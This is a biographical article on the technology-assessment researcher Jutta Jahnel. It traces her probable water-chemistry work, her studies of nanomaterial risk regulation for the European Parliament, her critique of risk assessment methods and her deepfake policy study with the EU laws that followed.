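# Jutta Jahnel: from chemical risk research to technology assessment of AI

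## Training in chemistry and the institute in Karlsruhe

Jutta Jahnel is a researcher at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in south-western Germany. Her work there ranges from the risks of engineered nanomaterials (materials deliberately structured at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres) to deepfakes, the regulation of artificial intelligence and whether people could lose control of it.

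### Technology assessment and its clients

Technology assessment is research on the consequences of a technology, done to advise parliaments, governments and the public. The US Congress created the first permanent body for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 to help members who had to vote on technical subjects without much expertise. Congress closed the office in 1995, but by then several European parliaments had set up similar units.

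A typical study describes what a technology can do, works out who stands to gain or lose from it, and ends with options for legislators, usually leaving the choice to them. The evidence comes from published research and conversations. ITAS's *Tackling Deepfakes in the new AI Legislative Framework* outlines a project on AI-made images, sound and video that pass for authentic. The team planned to interview experts from universities, NGOs and companies, then trace the effects on individuals, on areas such as social media, and on society's trust in information.

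Technology assessment has a timing problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Legislators can still steer a young technology, but nobody knows yet what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, firms and users depend on it and changing it is expensive. Technology assessors mostly respond by starting early, so they often work with little evidence.

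ITAS covers six fields, including energy, mobility and "visions and ethics", and its research groups study subjects ranging from radioactive waste to the bioeconomy. A group for digital technologies works on AI. ITAS's *Research group “Digital Technologies and Societal Change” (DigIT)* lists the group's themes as digital democracy, trust and risk of AI, governance, and the digitalisation of work. The group uses social science methods and involves stakeholders in its research. KIT (2021) described Jahnel's subject as the social dimension of learning systems, meaning software that derives its behaviour from data.

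The institute has two parliaments as regular clients. It runs the Office of Technology Assessment (TAB, from its German initials) for the German Bundestag and leads the European Technology Assessment Group (ETAG), a consortium of institutes that works for the European Parliament.

The European Parliament's side of that arrangement is STOA, the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, whose initials come from its older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. Members of the European Parliament sit on the panel, choose the topics and commission studies from outside institutes such as those in ETAG. STOA itself cannot propose or amend laws. Members and committees may use its studies, ignore them or adopt only one of many options, so the influence of any single study is hard to trace. This is true of a good part of Jahnel's work, because her work on both nanomaterials and deepfakes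 includes studies for the Parliament.

### How assessors judge a chemical

Jahnel's nanomaterial studies start from a procedure that toxicologists and authorities had long used for ordinary chemicals. Its standard form comes from *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a report by the US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. A committee of the council wrote the report after years of disputes over how federal agencies judged suspected carcinogens. Critics suspected that the agencies let the decisions they wanted shape the science they reported.

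The committee answered by distinguishing risk assessment, the scientific estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk management, the decision on what to do about it. Cost, law and politics can legitimately influence risk management. The committee wanted the two clearly separated in reasoning, but not assigned to separate organisations. It then divided risk assessment into four steps.

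In hazard identification, assessors ask whether a substance can cause a particular harm, such as liver damage or cancer. The evidence comes from animal tests, cell experiments and studies of exposed people. In dose-response assessment, they then determine how the probability or severity of that harm changes with the dose. For many substances that do not cause cancer, toxicologists look for the highest dose at which test animals showed no adverse effect and divide it by a safety factor. This factor is usually 100, which is ten because humans may be more sensitive than the animals, multiplied by another ten because some humans are more sensitive than others. The result is a tolerable daily intake, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

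Exposure assessment has nothing to do with toxicity. Here assessors estimate how much of the substance people take in, by what route, how often and for how long. In risk characterisation they put the dose-response and exposure results together and describe the risk, including how uncertain they are about it. For a substance with a tolerable intake, the core of this step is a single division:

$$\text{hazard quotient} = \frac{\text{daily intake}}{\text{tolerable daily intake}}$$

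In an example with invented numbers, rats tolerate 10 milligrams of a preservative per kilogram of body weight each day without visible harm. Dividing this dose by 100 gives a tolerable daily intake of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. An adult who weighs 60 kilograms drinks two litres of water a day, containing 0.5 milligrams of the preservative per litre, and takes in another 2 milligrams with food. The total is 3 milligrams a day, or 0.05 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing this by the tolerable intake gives a quotient of 0.5. Assessors normally see no reason for concern when the quotient is below 1.

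A child of 15 kilograms who gets 2 milligrams a day from the same water and food takes in about 0.13 milligrams per kilogram, which gives a quotient of 1.3. The safety margin is smaller than the assessors wanted, but the child will not necessarily fall ill, since the intake is still 75 times lower than the dose the rats tolerated. Risk managers then decide whether to ban the preservative, lower the permitted amount or wait for better data.

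The calculation is simple, but its inputs are uncertain. If the laboratory's method finds only half of the preservative in the food, the adult's real intake is 5 milligrams and the correct quotient is 0.83, not 0.5. The safety factor is a convention. The committee of 1983 acknowledged that scientific evidence is lacking at many points, for instance when assessors reason from high doses in rats to low doses in people, and that assessors then have to rely on judgement. The calculation also assumes that mass is the right measure of dose, which is doubtful for engineered nanomaterials.

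### A doctorate in engineering and an inference

Analytical chemists usually make measurements of this kind, and Jahnel was probably one before she came to ITAS. Her first degree, the title and year of her doctoral thesis and the date she joined the institute are unconfirmed. *Online-Vortrag Deepfakes*, the University of Graz's notice of a public online talk, offers a clue by giving her title as "Dr.-Ing.", the German doctorate in engineering. Chemists in Germany more often hold a doctorate in natural science, the Dr. rer. nat.

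In the 1990s a chemist who signed as J. B. Jahnel published on water chemistry at the Engler-Bunte-Institut of the University of Karlsruhe. The university merged in 2009 with the large research centre outside the city to form KIT. J. B. Jahnel's first name was almost certainly Jutta. The best evidence is in the thesis of Brinkmann (2003), a former doctoral student at the institute's chair of water chemistry. *Alkalischer und solarinduzierter Abbau von natürlicher organischer Materie* thanks "Dr. Jutta Jahnel" as one of four people who corrected the text. Its bibliography also contains a 2002 book chapter by J. B. Jahnel, Brinkmann, Gudrun Abbt-Braun and Fritz Frimmel, the professor who gave Brinkmann his place at the chair. It is unlikely that two different Jahnels worked this closely with Brinkmann.

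It is less certain that this is the same Jahnel who worked at ITAS. The name, city and title all match. Brinkmann held a chemist's diploma but received a Dr.-Ing. because he took his doctorate in the Faculty of Chemical Engineering and Process Engineering. A chemist who took the same route would have the title that appears in the Graz notice. Training in environmental chemistry would also fit someone who went on to study the risks of nanomaterials. However, the Dr.-Ing. is a common degree in a city with a large technical university, and nothing rules out two women of the same name. The identification is a likely inference. If it is right, Jahnel was publishing by 1993 and had her doctorate by 2003.

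### Amino acids and sugars in brown water

J. B. Jahnel's papers deal with humic substances, which give bog lakes and dark soils their colour. These substances form from the remains and excretions of plants, animals and microbes, and bacteria digest them poorly. According to Brinkmann, they make up 40 to 60 percent of the dissolved organic carbon in rivers and lakes and 70 to 90 percent in wetlands. They are important for the carbon cycle and for waterworks, which have to treat water that contains them.

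Humic substances are also hard to analyse because they are a mixture of molecules with no single formula. Their molar masses range from about 500 to 5,000 grams per mole, and they are roughly half carbon by weight, with a good deal of oxygen and only 1 to 2 percent nitrogen. Water chemists therefore define them by the procedure used to isolate them. They acidify the filtered sample to pH 2, run it over a porous resin that retains the humic substances, and then wash these off with sodium hydroxide at pH 12. The part that stays dissolved in acid is called fulvic acids, and the rest is called humic acids.

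Chemists can study the structure of humic substances, which are mixtures, by breaking them up and identifying the pieces. Hot acid or lye does this roughly, while enzymes are more selective. In 1993, Jahnel and three co-authors, including Abbt-Braun and Frimmel, published a paper on an enzymatic method for characterising humic substances. CSIRO Publishing's *Articles citing this paper* lists it as citing an older study by J. N. Ladd and P. G. Brisbane, who had used protein-splitting enzymes to free amino acids from the humic acids of soil. In 1995, Jahnel and Frimmel published a study of the amino acids that enzymes release from humic substances.

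Protein-splitting enzymes cut the bonds that link amino acids in a protein and leave most other bonds alone. Any amino acid they release must therefore have been part of a protein-like chain that the enzyme could reach. Amino acids that hot acid releases but the enzymes do not were attached in some other way or buried inside the material. The comparison also helps show what bacteria could use as food, since they too use enzymes. A low yield from the enzymes may mean that the protein is absent or that humic substances have inhibited the enzyme.

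In *HPAE-PAD*, Jahnel and co-authors (1998) tested a way to measure eleven monosaccharides, the simple sugars that make up larger carbohydrates. The title abbreviates the name of the method, high-performance anion-exchange chromatography with pulsed amperometric detection. In a strongly alkaline solution, sugars lose a proton and become negatively charged, so a column with a positively charged surface can hold them. Each sugar binds to the column with a slightly different strength and leaves it at a different time. An electrode at the exit oxidises the sugar, and the current shows how much of it there is. Rapid changes of voltage keep the electrode clean. Electrical detection is useful because sugars absorb hardly any of the light that standard detectors rely on.

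The team compared three columns for precision and for the smallest amount of sugar each could detect. The CarboPac PA10 separated the monosaccharides in a single run and had the lowest detection limits, though other analysts have found that mannose and xylose tend to leave this column together.

Most of the sugar in natural organic matter is bound in long chains or in the humic material. The chemist has to split it off with water, usually in hot acid, before the column can sort it, and loses some of the sugar in the process. Jahnel and her co-authors recovered between 56 and 83 percent of each sugar except fructose, which is known to break down easily in acid. An analyst who did not correct for the loss would report 17 to 44 percent too little of these sugars. The method was still sensitive enough to measure bound sugars in the water of a bog lake and in a soil extract without concentrating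 the samples first.

One reason to measure the sugars directly was that Brinkmann found that the amount of tartronic acid, a small acid that humic substances release in lye, did not follow their carbohydrate content. Chemists had suggested that the acid comes from these carbohydrates, in which case it could have been used to estimate the sugar.

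## Nanomaterial risks: work for the European Parliament and a critique of the method

Jahnel's earliest known work at ITAS is an October 2010 report to the European Parliament, part of a project that began that January. She probably joined the institute not long before. ITAS's *Nanotechnology and health* lists five team members for the institute's previous project on nanoparticles and health, which ran from 2006 to 2009, and she is not among them. This is weak evidence, since she could have been working on something else there. If she is the Karlsruhe water chemist, her record has a gap between 2003 and 2010.

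### The NanoSafety project

The new project, NanoSafety, started while the European Commission and the European Parliament disagreed about whether existing law covered the risks of nanomaterials. In 2008 the Commission had concluded that it did in principle. The Parliament rejected this in April 2009, citing the lack of data and test methods, and asked for changes to the law on chemicals and worker protection. Manufacturers were already putting nanoparticles into sunscreens, paints, tyres and textiles.

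STOA commissioned a study of how to regulate the particles under such uncertainty. Torsten Fleischer of ITAS led it and signed the interim report with Jahnel, Stefanie Seitz and two colleagues from the Institute of Technology Assessment in Vienna, Ulrich Fiedeler and Myrtill Simkó, so none of its findings can be credited to Jahnel alone. The project ran until October 2011, or until that June according to *NanoSafety (STOA)*, a record by EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies.

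Regulators first need to know which materials count as nanomaterials. Manufacturers are interested in nanoparticles because substances can behave differently at this scale. Gold, for example, hardly reacts in bulk but works as a catalyst in nanoparticle form. In *NanoSafety*, Fleischer, Jahnel and colleagues (2010) preferred to define nanomaterials by size, from 1 nanometre to at most 100, because they thought a definition based on new properties would be hard to use in law. The size rule is crude because it includes some materials that show no sign of harm and can exclude clumps wider than 100 nanometres that still behave like nanoparticles. The team therefore regarded the upper limit as a political choice.

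Research on toxicity was plentiful but hard to use. The number of papers had grown by nearly 600 percent between 2000 and 2007, yet nobody had done an epidemiological study of people exposed to engineered nanoparticles. Toxicologists therefore relied on studies of ultrafine particles in the air. Inhalation appeared to be the main route into the body. About 90 percent of 1-nanometre particles stop in the nose and throat, while about half of 20-nanometre particles reach the alveoli, the tiny sacs where the blood takes up oxygen. No more than 5 percent seemed to pass from the lungs into the blood and other organs. Healthy skin appeared to keep out the particles in sunscreens.

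Long, rigid carbon nanotubes gave more cause for concern. Macrophages, the cells that clear foreign matter from the lungs, cannot engulf such tubes if they are longer than about 15 micrometres, and the tubes then cause the same kind of damage as other fibres. Many other results were difficult to interpret because experimenters had often failed to characterise the particles they tested or had used very high doses. Some had dispersed fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon, with solvents that may have been toxic themselves. Most experiments that found no harm went unpublished, so the literature probably looked more alarming than it should have.

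Even less was known about exposure. Most measurements came from workplaces, and only two modelling studies covered consumers and the environment. Most instruments could not distinguish engineered particles from soot or welding fumes. Risk characterisation involves dividing exposure by the tolerable intake, so it requires an exposure figure. The team concluded that a scientifically reasonable risk characterisation was not feasible and probably would not be for years.

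The Parliament still had to decide what to do in the meantime. Some participants in the debate wanted to treat all nanomaterials as suspect and supervise them from production to disposal. The team asked whether authorities had the resources for this, and how a material that proved safe could be released from supervision. Others wanted rules only for materials with evidence of harm, or with worrying properties such as insolubility and persistence in the body. This would burden industry less but would rely on the same incomplete toxicology.

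Most legal scholars and politicians preferred to amend existing laws one at a time, above all REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation of 2006. Under REACH, firms must supply safety data before they can sell a substance, and the more of it they make, the more data they must supply. Those who called for a new law had mostly not worked out what it would contain. The team suggested exploring a new law but did not endorse one.

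It also looked at voluntary registers, with discouraging results. A British scheme with a 13-page form attracted 13 submissions in two years, two of them from universities. In the United States, 29 companies had reported 123 nanomaterials by December 2008, when the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that about 1,300 were on the market. Swiss researchers got a better response with a questionnaire, which 58 percent of 1,626 firms returned. They estimated that about 500 Swiss companies made or used nanoparticles, but only about 20 types. The counts of 20, 123 and 1,300 differ partly because they rest on different definitions.

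Codes of conduct had a similar weakness. The Commission's 2008 code held researchers accountable for the effects of their work on future generations, but nobody checked whether they complied. Switzerland's six largest retailers had a code that asked suppliers to declare nanomaterials and their possible hazards. The team expected more from this code because suppliers could hardly ignore companies that dominated the market.

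In their interim recommendations, Fleischer and colleagues favoured a provisional ranking of materials for the transition, based on physical and chemical properties and plausible exposure. They also wanted a single legal definition, standard test methods and the publication of experiments that found no effect. Jahnel later cited the 127-page final report, Fleischer's *Nanosafety* (2012), as joint work by Fleischer, herself and Seitz.

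### Two focus groups

The team also held two focus groups, moderated discussions among laypeople, in Karlsruhe and Vienna. Fleischer, Jahnel and colleagues reported on them to STOA in *NanoSafety* (2011), and Fleischer, Julia Haslinger, Jahnel and others followed with an article in 2012. According to the article's abstract in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Risk management for synthetic nanoparticles*, the participants knew they had to consider both opportunities and risks, but thought it impossible to strike a reasonable balance because they lacked knowledge and clear information.

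Most participants wanted labels on products that contain nanoparticles, so that they could choose for themselves. They also expected the government and consumer organisations to monitor such products. They had almost no trust in research by industry.

Fleischer and his co-authors considered the two group discussions useful for concern assessment, which is research into what people fear about a technology and expect from it. Two discussions cannot show what Europeans think, and the team did not treat them as an opinion poll. They also warned against reading the statements as stable attitudes or deriving policy from them, because people who know little about a subject often form their views while they talk.

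### Measuring the dose

Fleischer and colleagues considered mass a problematic measure of dose for nanoparticles, which have far more surface per milligram than the same material in bulk, and chemical reactions take place at the surface. For spheres of diameter $d$ and density $\rho$ with a total mass $M$, the number of particles $N$ and their total surface area $A$ are:

$$N = \frac{6M}{\pi \rho d^3}, \qquad A = N \pi d^2 = \frac{6M}{\rho d}$$

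If the diameter of particles falls from 100 to 10 nanometres and their total mass stays the same, their total surface area grows by a factor of 10 and their number by a factor of 1,000. At a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre, roughly that of the titanium dioxide in sunscreen, one milligram of material contains about 480 billion spheres 100 nanometres across. Their total surface area is 150 square centimetres, about the size of a postcard. At 10 nanometres, the same milligram contains about 480 trillion spheres, with a total surface area of about two and a half sheets of A4 paper.

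This could make the calculated tolerable intake too high. Suppose that rats tolerate 10 milligrams of the larger spheres per kilogram of body weight, and that assessors use this figure for the smaller spheres too. Dividing it by the usual safety factor of 100 gives a tolerable intake of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. If the harm depends on surface area, rats would tolerate only 1 milligram of the smaller spheres, so the safety margin would be 10 instead of 100. If it depends on the number of particles, they would tolerate only 0.01 milligrams, so the calculated intake would be ten times too high even for rats.

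Nanoparticles clump together in body fluids and become coated with proteins, so cells may be exposed to less bare surface than the formula predicts. Silver and copper particles seem to do harm partly by releasing ions, so the dissolved mass may also matter. In 2010, toxicologists had several candidates for a better measure but had not agreed on one.

### The 2015 article

There was still no agreement on dose five years later, as Jahnel (2015) noted in *Conceptual Questions and Challenges Associated with the Traditional Risk Assessment Paradigm*, a single-author article in the journal *NanoEthics*. Most scientists thought the standard methods only needed adjusting for nanomaterials. Jahnel agreed that there were technical problems to fix, but argued that nanomaterials also exposed weaknesses in risk assessment generally and in the way governments use it.

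The standard procedure deals with one chemical at a time. Nanomaterials have nothing in common except their size, and a single substance can come in many forms, which may change during the life of a product. Assessors therefore have to examine each form separately. Jahnel thought this so slow and expensive that it could bring decisions to a standstill. Computer models that predict toxicity from a material's structure would have saved time, but they were not yet available for nanomaterials.

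She also thought that risk assessment makes science look more certain than it is. Assessors usually fill gaps in the data with a default factor or a reasonable worst case, often based on fresh particles at high concentrations. In a cell culture, a high dose can cover the cells and kill them, which makes a harmless material look toxic. Tests can also miss dangers, since most looked for early effects such as inflammation and few looked for cancer. More data would not necessarily settle the matter, because groups of experts ask different questions and rely on different evidence, so officials may get contradictory advice.

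The experts' own role also troubled Jahnel. She pointed out that even under the American scheme of 1983, scientists choose which harms to study and how cautious a safety factor to apply. Both choices depend partly on values. An assessor who picks a factor of 100 instead of 10 has decided how much protection people should get, even if the decision looks technical. Jahnel argued that facts and values are too entangled in this work to separate strictly. She later wrote a paper on normative choices in AI regulation.

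Part of this criticism concerns how authorities applied the scheme. The 1983 committee had wanted assessors and managers to communicate in both directions, which Jahnel acknowledged by quoting it. After the food controversies of the mid-1990s, the EU separated the two groups further by putting them in different institutions.

Jahnel considered several additions to the standard procedure. One is control banding, which comes from the pharmaceutical industry. Employers rate a material's hazard and the workers' exposure on scales of a few levels, then look up the protective measures in a grid. This is quick and cautious, but the result depends heavily on how they rate the material. Jahnel concluded that such tools could complement a full assessment but not replace it.

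She had more hope for changes to the procedure itself, and compared three proposals. The International Risk Governance Council wanted to add concern assessment to the scientific assessment. Nobody had put its scheme into practice. Jahnel suggested this might be because values are hard to turn into concrete measures and safety regulators had no powers to consider social issues. The US National Research Council, which had produced the original scheme, proposed in 2009 that officials, scientists and interested groups define the problem together at the start. It also set time limits to ensure the discussion ended in a decision. In a scheme for food safety, Marion Dreyer and Ortwin Renn combined early discussion with more precaution and a separate step for evaluating the results.

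All three involve people other than scientists in framing the question, which is the change Jahnel most wanted. She borrowed the term "risk assessment policy" from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards. For a nanoparticle in food packaging, for example, officials would consult scientists and other interested parties, then specify the minimum data they need and whether to count exposure from other products. They would also decide who takes part and what happens if the experts disagree. The scientists would do their assessment on these terms, and officials would choose the measures afterwards. The assessment would still involve value judgements, but outsiders could see and dispute them.

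The remedy is fairly modest, since consultation cannot establish whether surface area or particle number is the right measure of dose. Officials may also need some risk estimates before they can ask sensible questions about a new material. Jahnel discussed this difficulty and a possible solution, in which assessors and officials repeat data collection and evaluation several times.

Her own earlier work gives a stronger reason for doubt. *Gestaltungsspielräume für RRI* (Jahnel and Fleischer 2014), a set of slides for a Vienna conference, describes two attempts to involve outsiders in EU rules on nanomaterials. One was a public consultation in 2010 on a draft definition. A majority of respondents agreed on five of its eleven main points, a majority objected to two, and opinion on the other four was divided. Only consensus led to changes. Jahnel and Fleischer judged the definition that the Commission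 recommended in 2011 neither practicable nor enforceable.

In the other case, authorities, companies and NGOs tried to settle whether REACH should treat nanomaterials as new substances or as special forms of old ones. They needed a consensus and could not reach one, so they made no decision. The group concluded that the open issues required decisions beyond the scientific arguments, which supports Jahnel's view of the problem. But the failure to agree also suggests that wider participation helps only if somebody has the authority to decide when the participants disagree. Jahnel herself wrote in 2015 that "participation" and "responsibility" would "remain empty words" without concrete procedures.

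### The regulators' answer

European authorities saw less need for change. The European Commission's scientific committee on emerging health risks and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) both held that the existing methods were suitable in principle. Experts at the OECD, which issues international test guidelines, took a similar view and expected that adjusting the tests would solve most problems. In its *Second Regulatory Review on Nanomaterials* (2012), as Jahnel summarised it, the Commission planned small amendments to the annexes of REACH and more guidance, but no substantial change for the next few years.

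The best argument for assessing nanomaterials case by case is that size alone does not make a particle dangerous. Casein micelles, the protein particles that carry calcium in milk, are natural nanoparticles, and a rule strict enough for long carbon nanotubes would be absurd for them. Jahnel accepted that only case-by-case assessment could account for such variety, but she objected to the time it takes. Assessors can shorten that time by grouping similar materials.

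EU guidance has since become more specific. Since January 2020 REACH has required firms to describe each "nanoform" of a substance by its size, shape, surface treatment and surface area, though they may group similar forms. EFSA updated its guidance for food in 2021. The Commission revised its definition of nanomaterials in 2022 but kept size as the criterion, so at least half of the particles, by number, must measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. The basic procedure has survived, and the toxicologist Andrea Haase (2023) still presented its four steps as the current state of risk assessment in *New Approach Methodologies (NAMs) for risk assessment of nanomaterials*.

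Jahnel's last known publications on nanomaterials date from 2015. Besides the *NanoEthics* article, she published a 37-page chapter that year, "Addressing the challenges to the risk assessment of nanomaterials", in a book on health and safety in nano-engineering. The chapter lists the gaps in knowledge at each of the four steps and discusses the benefits and weaknesses of the additional tools in more detail.

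## The turn to AI: deepfakes and disinformation

Jahnel moved from nanomaterials to AI some time between 2015, when she published her last known work on nanoparticles, and 2020, when two AI projects with her on the team began at ITAS. Nothing is known of her work in the years between, though the record may be incomplete. Her reasons for the change are unknown.

One of the projects dealt with public trust in software that learns from data and ran inside the institute until 2025. According to ITAS's *Social trust in learning systems*, Reinhard Heil led it, and the team included Torsten Fleischer, who had led NanoSafety. The researchers planned to draw on their earlier work in fields such as risk research and autonomous driving. Jahnel and Fleischer had both studied risk for years, so the change of subject may have been less abrupt than it appears from her list of publications. In 2023 the team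 turned to trust in regulators and the effect of false information on political opinion.

The other project was a study of deepfakes for STOA, which had also commissioned NanoSafety.

### The deepfake project

The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user who went by that name posted pornographic videos with the faces of celebrities and shared the code for making more. By 2020 the European Commission was preparing a law on AI, and STOA wanted options that the Parliament could use in the debate.

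The Rathenau Institute, a Dutch technology assessment body, coordinated the work. Its partners were ITAS, the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research and the Technology Centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jahnel led the ITAS part, with Linda Nierling and Leonhard Hennen. Their task was to discuss the social, ethical, economic and legal questions with outsiders, according to ITAS's *Project on dealing with deepfakes* (2020). Jahnel and Nierling co-authored the final study with five people from the other institutes.

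For *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues (2021) reviewed academic papers from 2019 to 2021 and 35 reports by bodies such as Europol and NATO. They browsed the forums where hobbyists swap deepfake software, interviewed nine experts and had three others review the policy options. They ran no experiments. They considered only deepfakes of people, although the same technology can alter other footage.

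The team described two techniques behind most deepfakes of the time. In a generative adversarial network, one program makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first program learns from every fake the second one catches, so its fakes improve as detection improves. An autoencoder compresses a picture of a face into a short numerical description and rebuilds the picture from it. To swap two faces, a programmer trains one compressor on pictures of both people but a separate rebuilding program for each. Feeding the first person's description into the second person's rebuilding program produces the second person's face with the first person's expression.

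In 2021, a few minutes of recorded speech could be enough to clone a voice. Current software needs only seconds. Most image generators now use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The technical chapters are therefore out of date, but the analysis of harm depends much less on how deepfakes are made.

### From one victim to a whole society

Van Huijstee and colleagues sorted the harms into psychological, financial and societal ones. Psychological harms include bullying and sexual extortion, and financial harms include payment fraud and share price manipulation. Societal harms include damage to elections, courts, science and national security.

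A single deepfake can do all of these in turn, which the team called cascading impacts. The harm usually starts with the person shown, may spread to a group or organisation, and can eventually affect society. For example, a fake video of a politician hurts her first. If voters believe it, her party may lose seats, and once the fraud comes out, people may trust elections less. A forged recording in a trial could harm the defendant and later the reputation of the courts.

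These scenarios are plausible, but nobody had measured such a cascade. The team's list also mixes harms that were already common, such as fake pornography, with others that people mainly feared. An experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020), whose paper the team cited, helps show the difference. The two researchers showed British participants a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. More viewers were unsure whether it was real than believed it, and the unsure ones had less trust in news on social media.

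Van Huijstee and colleagues concluded that society would have to become more distrustful of all recordings, although they also counted the loss of trust as a harm. If people doubt every recording, a politician caught on tape can more easily call the tape a fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Viewers and courts therefore also need ways to verify genuine recordings. The team proposed some, including guidelines for judges dealing with doubtful digital evidence.

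### The options of 2021 and EU law since

The team thought that a law on AI alone could not solve the problem. Film studios can make equally convincing fakes with 3D animation, and a fake does little harm to public opinion until somebody distributes it. Deepfakes are also hard to define in law, since a video that fools one audience may not fool another. The team therefore proposed measures in five "dimensions": technology, creation, circulation, target and audience. A four-page briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service, *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), summarises these measures for members of the Parliament.

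Several of the options have since become law in some form. Lawmakers had many other advisers, so the overlap does not show that they followed the study.

**Technology** concerns the companies that make deepfake software. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required only the users of such software to label the results. One option was to make the companies build labelling into their products. Article 50 of the final 2024 Act similarly requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that other software can detect. This helps only as long as the mark survives, and forgers can look for tools that do not add one.

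The team also suggested classifying deepfake software as high-risk, which would have obliged its makers to assess risks, keep documentation and provide for human oversight. The EU did not do this for deepfake software as such. Another option was to restrict access to the newest detection tools so that forgers could not train against them. But journalists and others with good reasons to check a video might lose access too.

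**Creation** concerns the people who make deepfakes. The draft Act exempted them from labelling where freedom of expression, art, science or law enforcement required it, and the team feared that a generous reading would leave many deepfakes unlabelled. The final version is stricter on art, requiring makers of obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works to disclose deepfakes, though they may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

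Law enforcement kept an exemption for legally authorised uses. *Deepfakes in Criminal Investigations* (2025) raises concerns about the degree of deception in such uses and the safety of the people whose likenesses investigators clone.

The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for its labelling duties. The duty to disclose a deepfake has a large gap, because it does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, the Act does not require a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home to label it, and a label would do little to help the classmate.

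For cases like this the team considered bans. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires EU countries to make it a crime to produce and publicly share sexually explicit fakes of people without their consent, if serious harm is likely. They have until June 2027 to change their laws. A ban under the AI Act on AI systems for sexualised deepfakes reportedly applies from December 2026. Its exact scope is unconfirmed, and its effect depends largely on whether it covers only apps sold for this purpose or also general image generators that people can misuse.

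The team also raised the possibility of a complete moratorium on deepfakes in political advertising. The EU has not imposed one. Its rules on political advertising, most of which have applied since October 2025, require labels showing who paid for an advertisement and limit the use of personal data to target voters.

The options for **circulation** concern online platforms, which could be required to run detection software and to remove deepfakes when a victim or a recognised monitoring organisation reports them. Platforms could also slow the spread of deepfakes, for instance by limiting the size of groups. The briefing's argument for slowing the spread is that freedom of speech is a fundamental right and "freedom of reach is not". This argument is incomplete, because a government that could limit the reach of any message could suppress it without a ban.

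The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers part of this. Platforms must let users report illegal content, deal first with reports from "trusted flaggers" and allow appeals. The largest platforms must also reduce risks to elections and fundamental rights, and the Act lists marking deepfakes prominently as one possible measure. The Act rules out a general obligation to monitor everything users upload.

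A simple calculation shows the trouble with compulsory detection. Suppose that users upload 10 million videos a day, of which 10,000 are deepfakes, and that the software catches 90 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of the genuine videos. It then flags 9,000 deepfakes and 99,900 genuine videos, so the share of flagged videos that are really fake is:

$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 99{,}900} \approx 8\%$$

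The numbers are invented, but real conditions could be worse. Van Huijstee and colleagues noted that small changes in how forgers make a deepfake can drastically reduce a detector's reliability, and that video compression on social media interferes with detection. Automatic removal would therefore delete many genuine videos, which is a good reason for the human oversight and appeal procedures the team wanted.

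**Target** means the person shown. Victims often cannot use their legal rights because they cannot identify the perpetrator, who usually acts anonymously. The team suggested national advisory bodies to help victims get fakes removed, go to court and find psychological support. The 2024 directive moves in this direction by providing for specialist support for victims of online violence and allowing authorities to order the removal of material.

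Another option was to add voice and facial data to the categories of sensitive data in the EU's data protection law. At present, a photograph of a face usually counts as sensitive only when software uses it to identify the person, which a forger does not need to do. The team also proposed a "data codicil", in which people could state how others may use their image after their death.

**Audience** covers everyone who might see a deepfake and pass it on. The team proposed systems for checking where a video comes from, lessons in media literacy and support for good journalism. These measures depend more on money and teaching than on legislation. They matter partly because viewers who get used to labels on deepfakes may take an unlabelled fake for a genuine recording.

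### Jahnel in public

The partners presented the study to members of the Parliament in 2021, and Jahnel explained it to the press that October. In KIT's press release *Deepfakes* (2021), headlined "Manipulations Threaten Democracy", she warned that the technology could spread disinformation very effectively. She argued that a fake can manipulate public opinion only if it is distributed, and that rules on the use of deepfakes "have to start with internet platforms and media companies". She was more specific than the study, which recommended a combination of measures without saying where to begin.

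Her other main concern was reliable evidence. In ITAS's *Deepfakes*, she called the technology a serious threat to science and democracy because both depend on such evidence. Her nanomaterial work had also dealt with poor evidence, such as missing exposure data and badly described particles, but with deepfakes someone creates the bad evidence deliberately.

Jahnel also saw good uses for the technology in art, medical research and visual displays for schools and museums. Boucher (2021), in *New STOA study on deepfakes and European policy*, added satire, video conferencing and creating voices for medical purposes. Some uses are hard to classify. For example, an American NGO used a fake video of North Korea's ruler to promote democracy. The video was political advertising, so a moratorium of the kind the team considered might have covered it.

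ITAS lists eight talks from the deepfake project in 2021 and 2022, for audiences ranging from KIT alumni to a university in Pune, India, but does not name the speakers. Jahnel gave the online lecture for the University of Graz on 1 June 2022, "Deepfakes: die Kehrseite der Kommunikationsfreiheit" (the flip side of the freedom to communicate). The university advertised it as an introduction to where deepfakes appear, how to recognise them, and their risks and opportunities. She probably gave several of the other talks too, since she led the project at ITAS.

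She had worked with Graz before, as the international partner in a citizens' forum about disinformation. The ethicist Thomas Gremsl ran it with the science communicator Hildrun Walter, and the Austrian province of Styria funded it. According to the University of Graz's *Wie Desinformation die Demokratie ins Wanken bringt*, researchers in ethics, science communication and technology assessment were to answer the public's questions, and citizens were to describe how they dealt with false news in everyday life and what worried them about it. The organisers also wanted to explain the EU's strategies against disinformation.

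The forum opened online on 31 May 2021. According to the University of Graz's *Falsche Fährte*, Gremsl, Walter and Jahnel planned to discuss current examples from social media. ITAS also announced discussions with citizens from Graz and Karlsruhe and set up a Facebook group for them. In 2015 Jahnel had wanted outsiders to help define the questions that risk assessors answer. The Graz forum was more modest, since the published plans included no role for officials and participants had no decision to influence.

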